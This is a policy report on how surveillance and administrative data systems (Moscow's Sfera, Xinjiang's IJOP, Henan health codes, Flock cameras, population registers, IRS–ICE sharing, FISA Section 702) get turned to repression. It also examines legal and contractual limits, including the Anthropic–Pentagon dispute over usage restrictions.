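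OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions of this kind in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that more than half took place on two public holidays, with 37 on Victory Day and 43 on Russia's national day. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 heard officials mention Sfera. Police charged none of them, but at least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement of a warning.

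OVD-Info knew of 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters by August 2023 (*The stalker state*, 2023). The real number may be much higher, since police and courts rarely record that they used the technology. The system was also used for its official purpose. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites the authorities' figure of 221 wanted criminal suspects detected in the metro in July 2021 alone. If those figures are typical, known political detentions were a small share of the total, and an official could truthfully report that the system mostly caught suspected criminals.

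Police later used the cameras to look for men avoiding the draft. Human Rights Watch (2022) describes a woman whom the system wrongly flagged as a draftee. Police released her but charged her with discrediting the army because of an anti-war tattoo on her palm. According to Infobae's *Vigilancia centralizada* (2026), the city had about 300,000 cameras by 2026, and a photographer who had received an electronic summons told the New York Times that he avoided the metro because of them.

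#### Who could have stopped it

Moscow's Department of Information Technologies supplied most of the footage, so it could have demanded a legal basis for each request. In at least one case, an officer testified that the department had sent footage along with a list of potential protesters. OVD-Info could not establish whether the department or the police had initiated this.

Russian courts gave little protection. By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits over preventive detentions, and in every case OVD-Info knew of, the trial court refused to find the detention illegal. About 90% of 153 appeals against findings of guilt in surveillance cases failed, according to a Reuters graphic. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolai Glukhin, whom police had arrested after he rode the metro with a life-size cutout of a political prisoner, but Russia had by then stopped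 complying with the court.

A 2022 Russian law requires the government to delete certain biometric data after ten days and bans transfers to third parties, but it exempts state security and law enforcement, according to RFE/RL's *'Significant' Risks As Facial Recognition In Russia's Subways Goes Regional*. The exemption meant that the new privacy rules would not stop further detentions, though it can't have caused those in 2022, because President Putin signed the law at the end of December.

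Face Pay could make matters worse because its users supply a recent photograph. In 2021 the newspaper Kommersant reported that photographs uploaded to a city services website would go to the police automatically, but the mayor's office denied this (The Moscow Times, 2021). A lawyer who supports political prisoners told RFE/RL in 2024 that he feared the detentions could extend to the payment system. Passengers on Moscow transport made 31 million trips using biometrics in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life*.

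### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) was repressive from the start. The Xinjiang Public Security Bureau developed it to identify security threats after attacks that included a 2014 market bombing in Ürümqi, and officials used it to single out Uyghurs for detention. They turned ordinary records to repression by feeding them into the platform.

Sania and colleagues list biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, as well as databases of second-hand cars. Officials could also record that someone had donated to a mosque or preached without authorisation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch researchers reverse-engineered the police app and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity. An electricity company needs meter readings to bill its customers, and an ordinary reading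 reveals almost nothing about a person's religion. But once police treat unusual readings as suspicious and can look up the household, the readings become grounds for questioning.

According to leaked Chinese documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", meaning the detention camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

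Sania and colleagues found little public information on any oversight of the platform. The police bureau ran it and acted on its results, so only an order from the bureau's superiors could have stopped it. A hospital or car dealer that objected to sharing its records would have had no independent authority to appeal to.

### Red codes in Henan

During the pandemic, Chinese health apps gave each person a coloured code. Green allowed entry to public places, while red meant possible infection and required quarantine. The system had to identify individuals because infection risk varied from person to person.

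In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province closed their online services, and depositors could not withdraw their savings. Some travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Luo (2022) reported in Fortune that several people left home with green health codes that turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station, which meant they could no longer move freely.

China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that an official investigation found 1,317 bank customers had received red codes. About two-thirds of them (871) were outside Henan. A rule based on infection or recent travel to the province is very unlikely to have picked out this group, so someone must have matched a list of depositors to health-code accounts. The officials changed only the colour assigned to certain names. By the test for enforcement tools, a customer of the banks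 was more likely to receive a red code than a neighbour with the same risk of infection.

Two senior officials in the city's epidemic command centre decided to do this and passed the order to two officials responsible for social stability and health codes, and to a deputy manager at the city's data company. All three carried it out, though any of them might have refused.

Provincial rules already prohibited this use of the codes. Investigators enforced them after depositors complained publicly, and the authorities dismissed one of the two senior officials and demoted the other. The three who had carried out the order received demerits. China Daily describes the motive only as "non-epidemic reasons", but Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that the officials had acted to prevent protests. The punishments may not have ended the practice. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue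 to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that by 8 July more depositors were in a similar situation, and that many said their codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline.

### Licence-plate cameras in the United States

Flock Safety sells cameras to police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations, mainly to solve crimes such as car theft. A camera photographs each passing car and records its plate, the time and the place. The customer owns the data, which Flock normally deletes after 30 days. The company has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues, and connects them to state and national police databases.

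Sharing records between towns changed what the system could do more than anything else. An officer searching one town's camera records can see who drove through that town, but an officer who can search the records of thousands of towns can reconstruct a journey across the country. Towns can turn on sharing by changing a setting, without installing new cameras.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. The following month CalMatters reported that Californian police had illegally shared licence-plate data with federal immigration agencies. Sania and colleagues found that informal arrangements of this kind let federal agencies get around state laws. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, argues in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is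 Not Inevitable* (2026) that private contractors let the government do things that would otherwise require a warrant.

#### Audits of vague reasons

An officer who searches Flock's network has to enter a reason, which is supposed to let auditors find abuse. But many officers enter something as vague as "investigation". If every search listed the same reason, the field would not help an auditor identify which searches were improper.

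The volume of searches makes checking harder still. Dave Maass and Rindala Alajaji of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, analysed more than 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025. An auditor who spent one minute on each would need more than 200,000 hours. Maass and Alajaji could find hundreds of searches connected with protests, by more than 50 agencies, because some officers had described them plainly, but an officer who wanted to hide such a search could have typed "investigation".

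Some of these searches may have concerned real crimes at protests, and immigration enforcement is not repression just because many people oppose it. The evidence that police used Flock to punish dissent is therefore weaker than the evidence from Moscow. The searches are still strong evidence that a search log can't restrain police who fill it in themselves.

#### What cities and the company did

Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies in August 2025, after Illinois officials found that US border agents had accessed the state's data. It also introduced filters to block certain searches about abortion and immigration in states that restrict such searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that officers could avoid the filters by giving a different reason for a search.

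Austin, Texas; Evanston, Illinois; and Cambridge, Massachusetts stopped using Flock's cameras in 2025. In February 2026, Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, cancelled a planned partnership. By September, the Intercept journalist Sam Biddle was describing the opposition to Flock as nonpartisan. Bondank and Matthew Cavedon of the Cato Institute wrote that the law had still not caught up (*The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, 2026).

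City councils could end their contracts with Flock, a power that nobody outside the Russian government had in Moscow. But a city that does so removes only its own cameras, and its residents still drive past those in neighbouring towns. Sania and colleagues add that Flock can't detect abuse by its users. They conclude that a fragmented system can be as hard to control as a centralised one, because responsibility is divided among the company, its customers and the police.

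### Population registers and the census

Administrative records were put to lethal use in the German-occupied Netherlands. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident that recorded the person's religion. After the German invasion in 1940, the head of the national inspectorate of population registers designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and officials used the records to compile lists for deportation.

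William Seltzer and Margo Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) compares the share of Jews who died in three occupied countries: 73% in the Netherlands, 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Population registers made it much harder to disappear, but they can't explain the whole difference, because the countries also differed in their occupation governments, their geography and the help available to people in hiding. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam register but destroyed only about 15% of the cards.

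Dutch governments before the war had not intended this use, and Dutch law could not have prevented it once Germany controlled the country. Leaving religion off the cards would have protected people more than any rule about who could read them.

The American case involved statistics as well as names. In early 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by area, in some cities down to the block. The army used the counts to plan the removal of people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government eventually interned about 120,000. Counts without names can be enough to find members of a group who live close together. If 38 of the 40 residents on a block belong to the group, a resident picked at random has a 95% chance of being a member.

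Census law protected names, but Congress suspended that protection in March 1942, within months of the country's entry into the war. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer reported documents showing that the Census Bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943.

### Measuring the effect in China

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) tried to measure how much surveillance changes what governments do in Chinese counties, which case studies can't show. The counties joined the Golden Shield Project, a national digital policing programme, at different times. Xu compared the change in counties that had joined with the change in counties that had not, a method called difference-in-differences.

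For example, suppose yearly arrests of activists rose from 2 to 5 in counties that joined, and from 2 to 3 in the others. The estimated effect would be

(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 additional arrests a year.

These numbers are invented. In the real data, Xu found that digital surveillance increased both arrests of political activists and spending on public security, while reducing the provision of public goods. He argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest. If he is right, surveillance can harm people the police never investigate.

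The method assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed similar trends. That assumption would be wrong if the government started by connecting the counties where it expected trouble, because arrests might have risen there anyway.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) studied that reverse effect in *AI-tocracy*. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

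They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Areas with more unrest buy more cameras, so comparing levels of unrest would be misleading. They relied instead on the fact that people protest more in some kinds of weather. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in the technology than in places that had invested less. This is better evidence than a simple comparison because officials don't choose the weather, but places that bought cameras may also have strengthened their police in other ways.

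The companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years, for commercial customers as well as governments. Purchases for political control can therefore improve products that others use for ordinary purposes. Both studies cover one authoritarian country, so their estimates can't be applied directly to a licence-plate network in Ohio.

### The system Amsterdam dropped

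SlimmeCheck also used personal data to select people for investigation, and a wrongful investigation could seriously harm a poor person. But Amsterdam tested it before relying on it and let outsiders examine the results.

Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun (2025) described the tests in MIT Technology Review. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant. Nationality was not one of them, but the model was still biased at first against people who were not Dutch. The developers tried to correct this by giving some of the training examples more weight. In a live pilot in 2023, the bias returned in a different form, with the model wrongly flagging more Dutch people and women.

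The city ended the project after the pilot. Sania and colleagues report that officials cited data showing the system performed worse than the existing process. They advise policymakers to set clear standards for success before a pilot, so that officials can withdraw a failing system without losing face.

Amsterdam's case is a useful contrast, though it concerned bias and accuracy, not the punishment of dissent. An accuracy test would not have stopped Sfera from being turned against protesters, because a system that correctly recognises them would pass. Amsterdam could also stop easily because its old process was still running, whereas Moscow's police would have had to give up a tool that was catching suspects every week.

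### What predicts conversion

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might make conversion more likely.

| System | Linked databases | Named individuals | One controlling authority | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sfera | Yes, including passports | Yes, through photographs | Yes | Law enforcement exempt |
| Xinjiang platform | Yes, very many | Yes | Yes | None known to be effective |
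| Henan health codes | A list of depositors matched to the app | Yes | Yes, within the city | Rules forbade the use |
| Flock | Yes, across thousands of cities | Indirectly, through number plates | No | Vary by state |
| Dutch registers | Municipal cards under national standards | Yes | Yes, under occupation | The occupier controlled them |
| US census, 1942–43 | Not needed | At first only counts | Yes | Congress suspended them |
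| SlimmeCheck (dropped) | Welfare records | Yes | Yes, the city | Dutch and European law |

Almost every row, including SlimmeCheck's, involves records of named people. Such records therefore seem to make repression easier without making it likely. The census shows that names aren't always necessary if the target is a group that lives together.

Linked databases make it quicker to turn an administrative system to repression. Moscow's police could use photographs of the population that the passport authorities had already taken. The recent dispute over using American tax data for immigration enforcement also concerned records that the government already held.

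Administrative systems can be turned to repression faster when a single authority controls them, but Flock's network shows that single control isn't necessary. Legal exemptions aren't necessary either, since the officials in Henan broke the rules. An exemption mainly affects what happens afterwards. The Henan depositors could point to a rule, and investigators punished the people who had broken it, whereas no first-instance court in Moscow is known to have found that the police broke any rule.

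Two other conditions separate the cases at least as well as the four in the table. One is whether officials can turn the system to repression without outsiders noticing. In Moscow and Henan, they only had to change a list, and no outsider would have noticed until people started being stopped. The other is whether people outside the project can see how it performs and the government is willing to act on what they find, as in Amsterdam. Seven notorious cases are too few to say how much each condition matters.

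Time matters too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government will come to power that wants to convert a system and is able to. Over 30 years, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

The Dutch registers were mainly a failure of this kind. They could have passed any reasonable review in 1938.

### How closely AI monitoring resembles these cases

Chip tracking resembles these systems least, because a list of chip locations does not record people's faces, beliefs or movements. The customer registers behind the new American remote-access rule are more like the Dutch cards, because they link names to ownership and national ties.

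Conversation scanning most resembles Sfera, because a provider's staff can also turn it to repression just by changing its targets. Users also reveal more to a chatbot than passengers do at a ticket gate. Private ownership gives some protection, since people can switch providers, but the Flock case shows that police can get access to private data through agreements that customers know little about. Enforcement tools most resemble the system in Henan, where officials blocked selected people by changing their status in a system everyone had to use.

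However, the operators in all these cases could read the data or at least search it by person. The cases are strong evidence against relying on restriction alone, but almost no evidence on whether removal works, because none of the systems used sealed hardware or cryptography that kept the operator from identifying people.

They also suggest one way that monitoring AI hardware could limit repression. Reuters found that at least three of the companies that supplied Moscow's facial-recognition algorithms had used chips from NVIDIA or Intel. Both chipmakers said that they stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022 and that they can't always know how customers use their products. Better customer checks might have let them refuse such buyers earlier. Measuring the chips' workload would have helped much less, because a chip does essentially the same calculation whether the system is searching for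 a missing child or a man who held up a peace poster.

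## Legal and contractual limits on use

Henan province in China punished officials who misused its health codes because a rule forbade it. Russian law, however, exempted the police from its biometric rules. Most AI monitoring tools also depend on rules to prevent misuse, since their operators can read the data. Those rules work only if someone is able and willing to enforce them, which is hardest when the government breaks them.

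### Who has to act

The table sets out six legal limits that leave a capacity in place but restrict its use.

| Limit | How it works | Who must act | When the executive is the party to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose limitation** | Data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one | Whoever holds the data, and a regulator or court that can overrule them | It can read the purpose broadly or ask the legislature for an exception |
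| **Warrant** | A judge approves a search in advance | The police, who have to apply, and an independent judge | It can argue that the search needs no warrant |
| **Barrier between agencies** | One agency may share records with another only under set conditions | Officials at the agency that holds the records | Both agencies answer to the same leader |
| **Retention limit** | The holder deletes records after a fixed time | The holder, and someone who checks | It can extend the period, but cannot recover records already destroyed |
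| **Audit** | A reviewer examines searches afterwards | Users who log their searches honestly, and the reviewer | It can often dismiss the reviewer |
| **Penalty** | Officials who break the rule face dismissal, damages or prison | Prosecutors, or victims who sue | Prosecutors may work for it, and victims may never find out |

Limiting how long data is kept comes closest to removing the capacity for repressive use. When a warrant is required, a judge reviews the proposed use before any harm occurs, but usually hears only from the police. Audits and penalties come afterwards and depend on an accurate record of what happened. Flock's search logs were often too vague to provide one.

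### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. Under this principle, called purpose limitation, a chatbot company that stores conversations to detect violent threats can't simply reuse them to rate job applicants.

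The organisation itself judges whether a new purpose is compatible, though a data protection authority or court can later disagree. Under Article 6(4), it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Under Article 5, public-interest archiving, research and statistics count as compatible if there are suitable safeguards.

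The organisation can skip the compatibility test if the person consents, or if EU or national law authorises the new use to protect an interest listed in Article 23, such as national security, public security or the prosecution of crime. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A parliament could therefore pass a law ordering chatbot companies to give conversations collected for another purpose to the police, and users would have to rely on the courts to decide whether the law met that standard.

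A separate directive covers the police's own use of data. It lets them reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises this and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Neither law covers the work of national intelligence agencies.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national law that requires telecoms companies to retain data falls under EU law even if its aim is national security. The court still allowed general retention for a limited time when a state faces a serious threat. The same reasoning would probably apply to an order forcing a chatbot company to keep conversations, because the company would be processing the data.

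Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can also order a ministry to stop processing data, but each EU member state decides whether they can fine public bodies.

### The AI Act's bans and their exceptions

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, whatever technology is used, while the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. The table lists the bans in the Act's Article 5 that are most relevant to surveillance.

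| Banned practice | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition, or other remote biometric identification, in public places for law enforcement | Searching for particular victims or missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
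| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, including for law enforcement |
| Building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated harm | None |

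Police who want to use an exception for live recognition need a national law that permits it, an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they have to stop and delete the results.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban events such as Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending was a minor offence punishable by a fine, far below the AI Act's four-year threshold. But the Act's ban covers only "real-time" identification, which includes identification after a short delay. If police photographed the crowd and searched for the faces a week later, the weaker rules for high-risk systems would apply.

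Those weaker rules generally require approval within 48 hours and forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, but they don't yet apply. The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and violations have been punishable by fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

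The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. If a police force used such a system for an ordinary investigation, the system would fall under the Act. Outsiders may have trouble discovering this, because intelligence agencies seldom disclose how they use their tools.

None of the bans clearly covers a government that scans chatbot conversations for criticism. Conversations are text, so the biometric rules don't apply, and the ban on social scoring would apply only if the government used the results to treat people badly in the ways the ban describes. The GDPR gives more protection, because Article 9 forbids processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as a law serving a substantial public interest.

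### American tax records and immigration enforcement

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but it does protect tax records. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under stringent conditions, which are set out in section 6103 of the tax code.

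In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that the IRS would help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people, and the acting head of the IRS resigned over it. That summer, ICE asked for the last known addresses of as many as 1.28 million people it suspected of living in the country unlawfully, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026). The IRS disclosed 47,289 records.

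#### The exception

The government relied on section 6103(i)(2), which lets the IRS disclose some information for non-tax criminal investigations. The requesting agency has to give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years involved, the legal authority for its investigation, and specific reasons why the information is relevant. Living in the country unlawfully is often a civil matter, so ICE had to connect its requests to crimes such as ignoring a deportation order.

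The exception gives less protection to addresses than to most of what people put on a tax return, but a valid request must already contain an address. The exception is therefore much more useful for checking or updating what investigators know about a suspect than for finding a million people.

#### The rulings

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | District court in Washington | Blocked the sharing procedure |
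| February 2026 | District court in Massachusetts | Blocked ICE from using IRS data for enforcement |
| February 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, in a separate case | Refused to block the sharing |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the November order |

The two appeals rulings concern different questions. FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports that the February panel declined to rule on whether the agreement between the agencies was legal, but found that the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. The September panel examined how the IRS had handled the requests and concluded that the procedure was probably illegal.

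The IRS's computers accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) adds that the IRS processed requests with entries such as "unknown address", and that ICE named the same contact person for all 1.28 million taxpayers. No official reviewed the requests one by one. The law required a reason for each disclosure, but the agencies checked only the format of the form.

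The procedure remained suspended as of the September ruling, but the IRS could still answer requests that met the statute's conditions. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the IRS must also notify the district court before making certain disclosures. The judges supported this requirement because unlawful disclosures would be hard or impossible to remedy. A Homeland Security spokesperson said the department would keep using all available legal tools to find and deport people with final removal orders.

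The legal limit stopped the data sharing, but only after the IRS had handed over tens of thousands of records. One official's resignation did not stop the agreement, and the IRS later admitted in court that it had shared some data improperly. Associations, unions and legal groups had to sue, which they could do because the agreement was public. If two agencies quietly transferred a customer list, the matter might never reach a judge.

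The court warned that officials who wilfully break section 6103 face steep civil and criminal penalties. A wilful disclosure can carry up to five years in prison, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the president could pardon the offender. Taxpayers can also claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, unless it resulted from a good-faith mistake about the law. If all 47,289 disclosures qualified and everyone sued, the minimum damages would total about $47 million. The Treasury would pay them with taxpayers' money, rather than the officials responsible paying.

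Sharing addresses to enforce immigration law is function creep. Whether it is also repression depends on whom the government selects and why. The case matters for AI monitoring because the IRS already held the data and needed only a new procedure to share them. A federal register of chip users would be easier to share, since the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act contains no comparable barrier to sharing within the government.

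### FBI searches for Americans' messages

In 2008, Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. In the process, the agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. FBI agents can then search the stored messages using an American's name, telephone number or email address.

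Agents repeatedly misused their power to search Section 702 data. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a critical analysis published by Just Security, lists protesters, members of Congress, journalists and campaign donors among the people they searched for. The analysis is linked to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants warrants for such searches.

#### The fall in searches

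The FBI used to count every search, but it now counts each search term once, however many times agents use it.

| Year | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not used | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not used | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Not used | 7,413 |

The figures for the newer method come from The Record, a cybersecurity news site, and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The FBI's figures for the most recent years run from December to November. Just Security compares about 200,000 searches in 2022 with 57,094 in 2023, a drop of more than 70%, but this mixes the two methods. By the newer method alone, searches fell by 52% that year.

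The 2021 figure is also a misleading baseline. About 1.9 million searches that year came from the response to a single Russian cyber threat, according to The Washington Times (2022). Without them, the older method would give about 1.5 million searches, close to the 1.32 million reported for 2020. Even from that lower baseline, searches fell by about 87% in 2022.

The first large drop in searches came after the FBI changed a default. Its systems had included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out, and the bureau changed two important systems so that agents had to opt in. It also required extra approval for batches of 100 or more search terms. Techdirt's *National Intelligence Report Shows FBI Warrantlessly Searched Americans' Data Millions Of Times* quotes an official account saying that the monthly average fell after these changes. Agents may therefore have had no particular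 wish to make many of the earlier searches.

A law passed in April 2024 added further checks. Before searching for an American, agents must now write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit each of these searches within 180 days. The law also banned most searches intended only to find evidence of ordinary crime. Searches fell by 90% in 2024, then rose by 34% in 2025, to 7,413.

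The evidence that procedure changed behaviour is strong, because the drops are large and two followed specific changes. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the FBI introduced several at once and demand for searches varies with events. The count can also be too high, since the FBI counts all 50 terms in a batch of 50 even if only one relates to an American.

#### Searches outside the count

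The recorded totals for 2024 and 2025 are also too low. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that agents had been using a filter to pick out people who were in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI didn't treat this as a search, so it didn't count these uses, and agents probably didn't get the required approvals. An audit of every logged search would have missed these uses. Just Security reports that the bureau disabled the filter in early 2025 and that the department had no access to data that would show whether past uses were justified.

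Supporters of the reforms can point to a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the board found that the FBI complied with the latest search rules 98.5% of the time. The board inferred that the changes were deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents might also be avoiding proper ones. Such reviewers are themselves vulnerable to dismissal, as President Trump had removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025.

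The Justice Department's inspector general also found fewer improper searches. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) notes that the review covered only one year. The inspector general reported that the FBI had considered letting supervisors who aren't lawyers approve some searches. The bureau decided against this for the time being but kept the option open.

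#### Why the capacity remains

The reforms made searching slower and riskier for agents, but the government kept the stored messages. Collection grew as searches fell. The estimated number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. By contrast, when Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records, it removed an archive from the government's possession.

The FBI can search only part of the Section 702 collection, covering about 3% of targets. That came to about 10,700 targets in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025. The Record reports that about 38% of searches returned data in 2024 and 28% in 2025, which works out to about 2,100 successful searches each year.

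Agencies can generally keep unreviewed messages for about five years. If a future attorney general weakened the approval rules as far as the law allowed, agents could look up what a critic had written to a foreign target years earlier, before the critic attracted any attention. Converting the system to this use would take a changed setting or an instruction to the lawyers who approve searches.

#### The warrant dispute and the law's expiry

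Critics want a judge to approve these searches. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the data for information about an American must be judged separately from collecting it under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The trial court later found searches in the case unconstitutional. Just Security argues that the drop in searches makes warrants practical, since courts could handle a few thousand applications far more easily than 200,000. Intelligence officials say the programme's value lies in its speed, and a warrant could delay an agent trying to warn the victim of a cyberattack. A warrant requirement fell one vote short in the House in 2024.

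Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that Congress had failed to extend it temporarily, with opposition from both parties. The immediate cause was a dispute over the president's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting intelligence chief. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that Democrats objected to his lack of experience and to his pursuit of the president's opponents over alleged mortgage fraud. They were unwilling to leave the power with someone they didn't trust, even with legal limits on its use.

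The surveillance continued after the law expired because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of it on 17 March 2026. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge had concerns about filtering tools at the FBI and other agencies. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they run out, in this case in March 2027. If Congress doesn't restore the law by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target of this kind of surveillance. The expiry does not in itself require agencies to delete messages they already have.

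### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also use a contract to limit how a government uses its tools. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these restrictions and allow "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

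The two positions differ most where surveillance is legal but extensive. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of millions of phones and asks a model to find everyone who attended a protest. A contract allowing all lawful use might permit this, and the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether it was lawful. Anthropic's restriction could forbid it even if they concluded that it was.

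On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

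#### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
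| **Ruling** | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that enforcing a contract in good faith didn't make Anthropic a saboteur, and that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. In Washington, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant under this law.

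Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings stood after the September decision. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling didn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

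#### Should a supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests partly on reliability. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block national-security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under its contract. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it won't refuse during an operation. Supplier limits also face a democratic objection, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier that can forbid surveillance could also forbid uses that voters want.

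On the other side, a company is ordinarily free to decide what it sells, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, so the Pentagon could plan around them. The law may also be slow to address what AI makes possible. Reading a million people's messages once required thousands of analysts, any of whom might have objected or talked to a journalist, but a model can do the same work without them. A rule is also a weak restraint on the executive if the executive can reinterpret it on its own.

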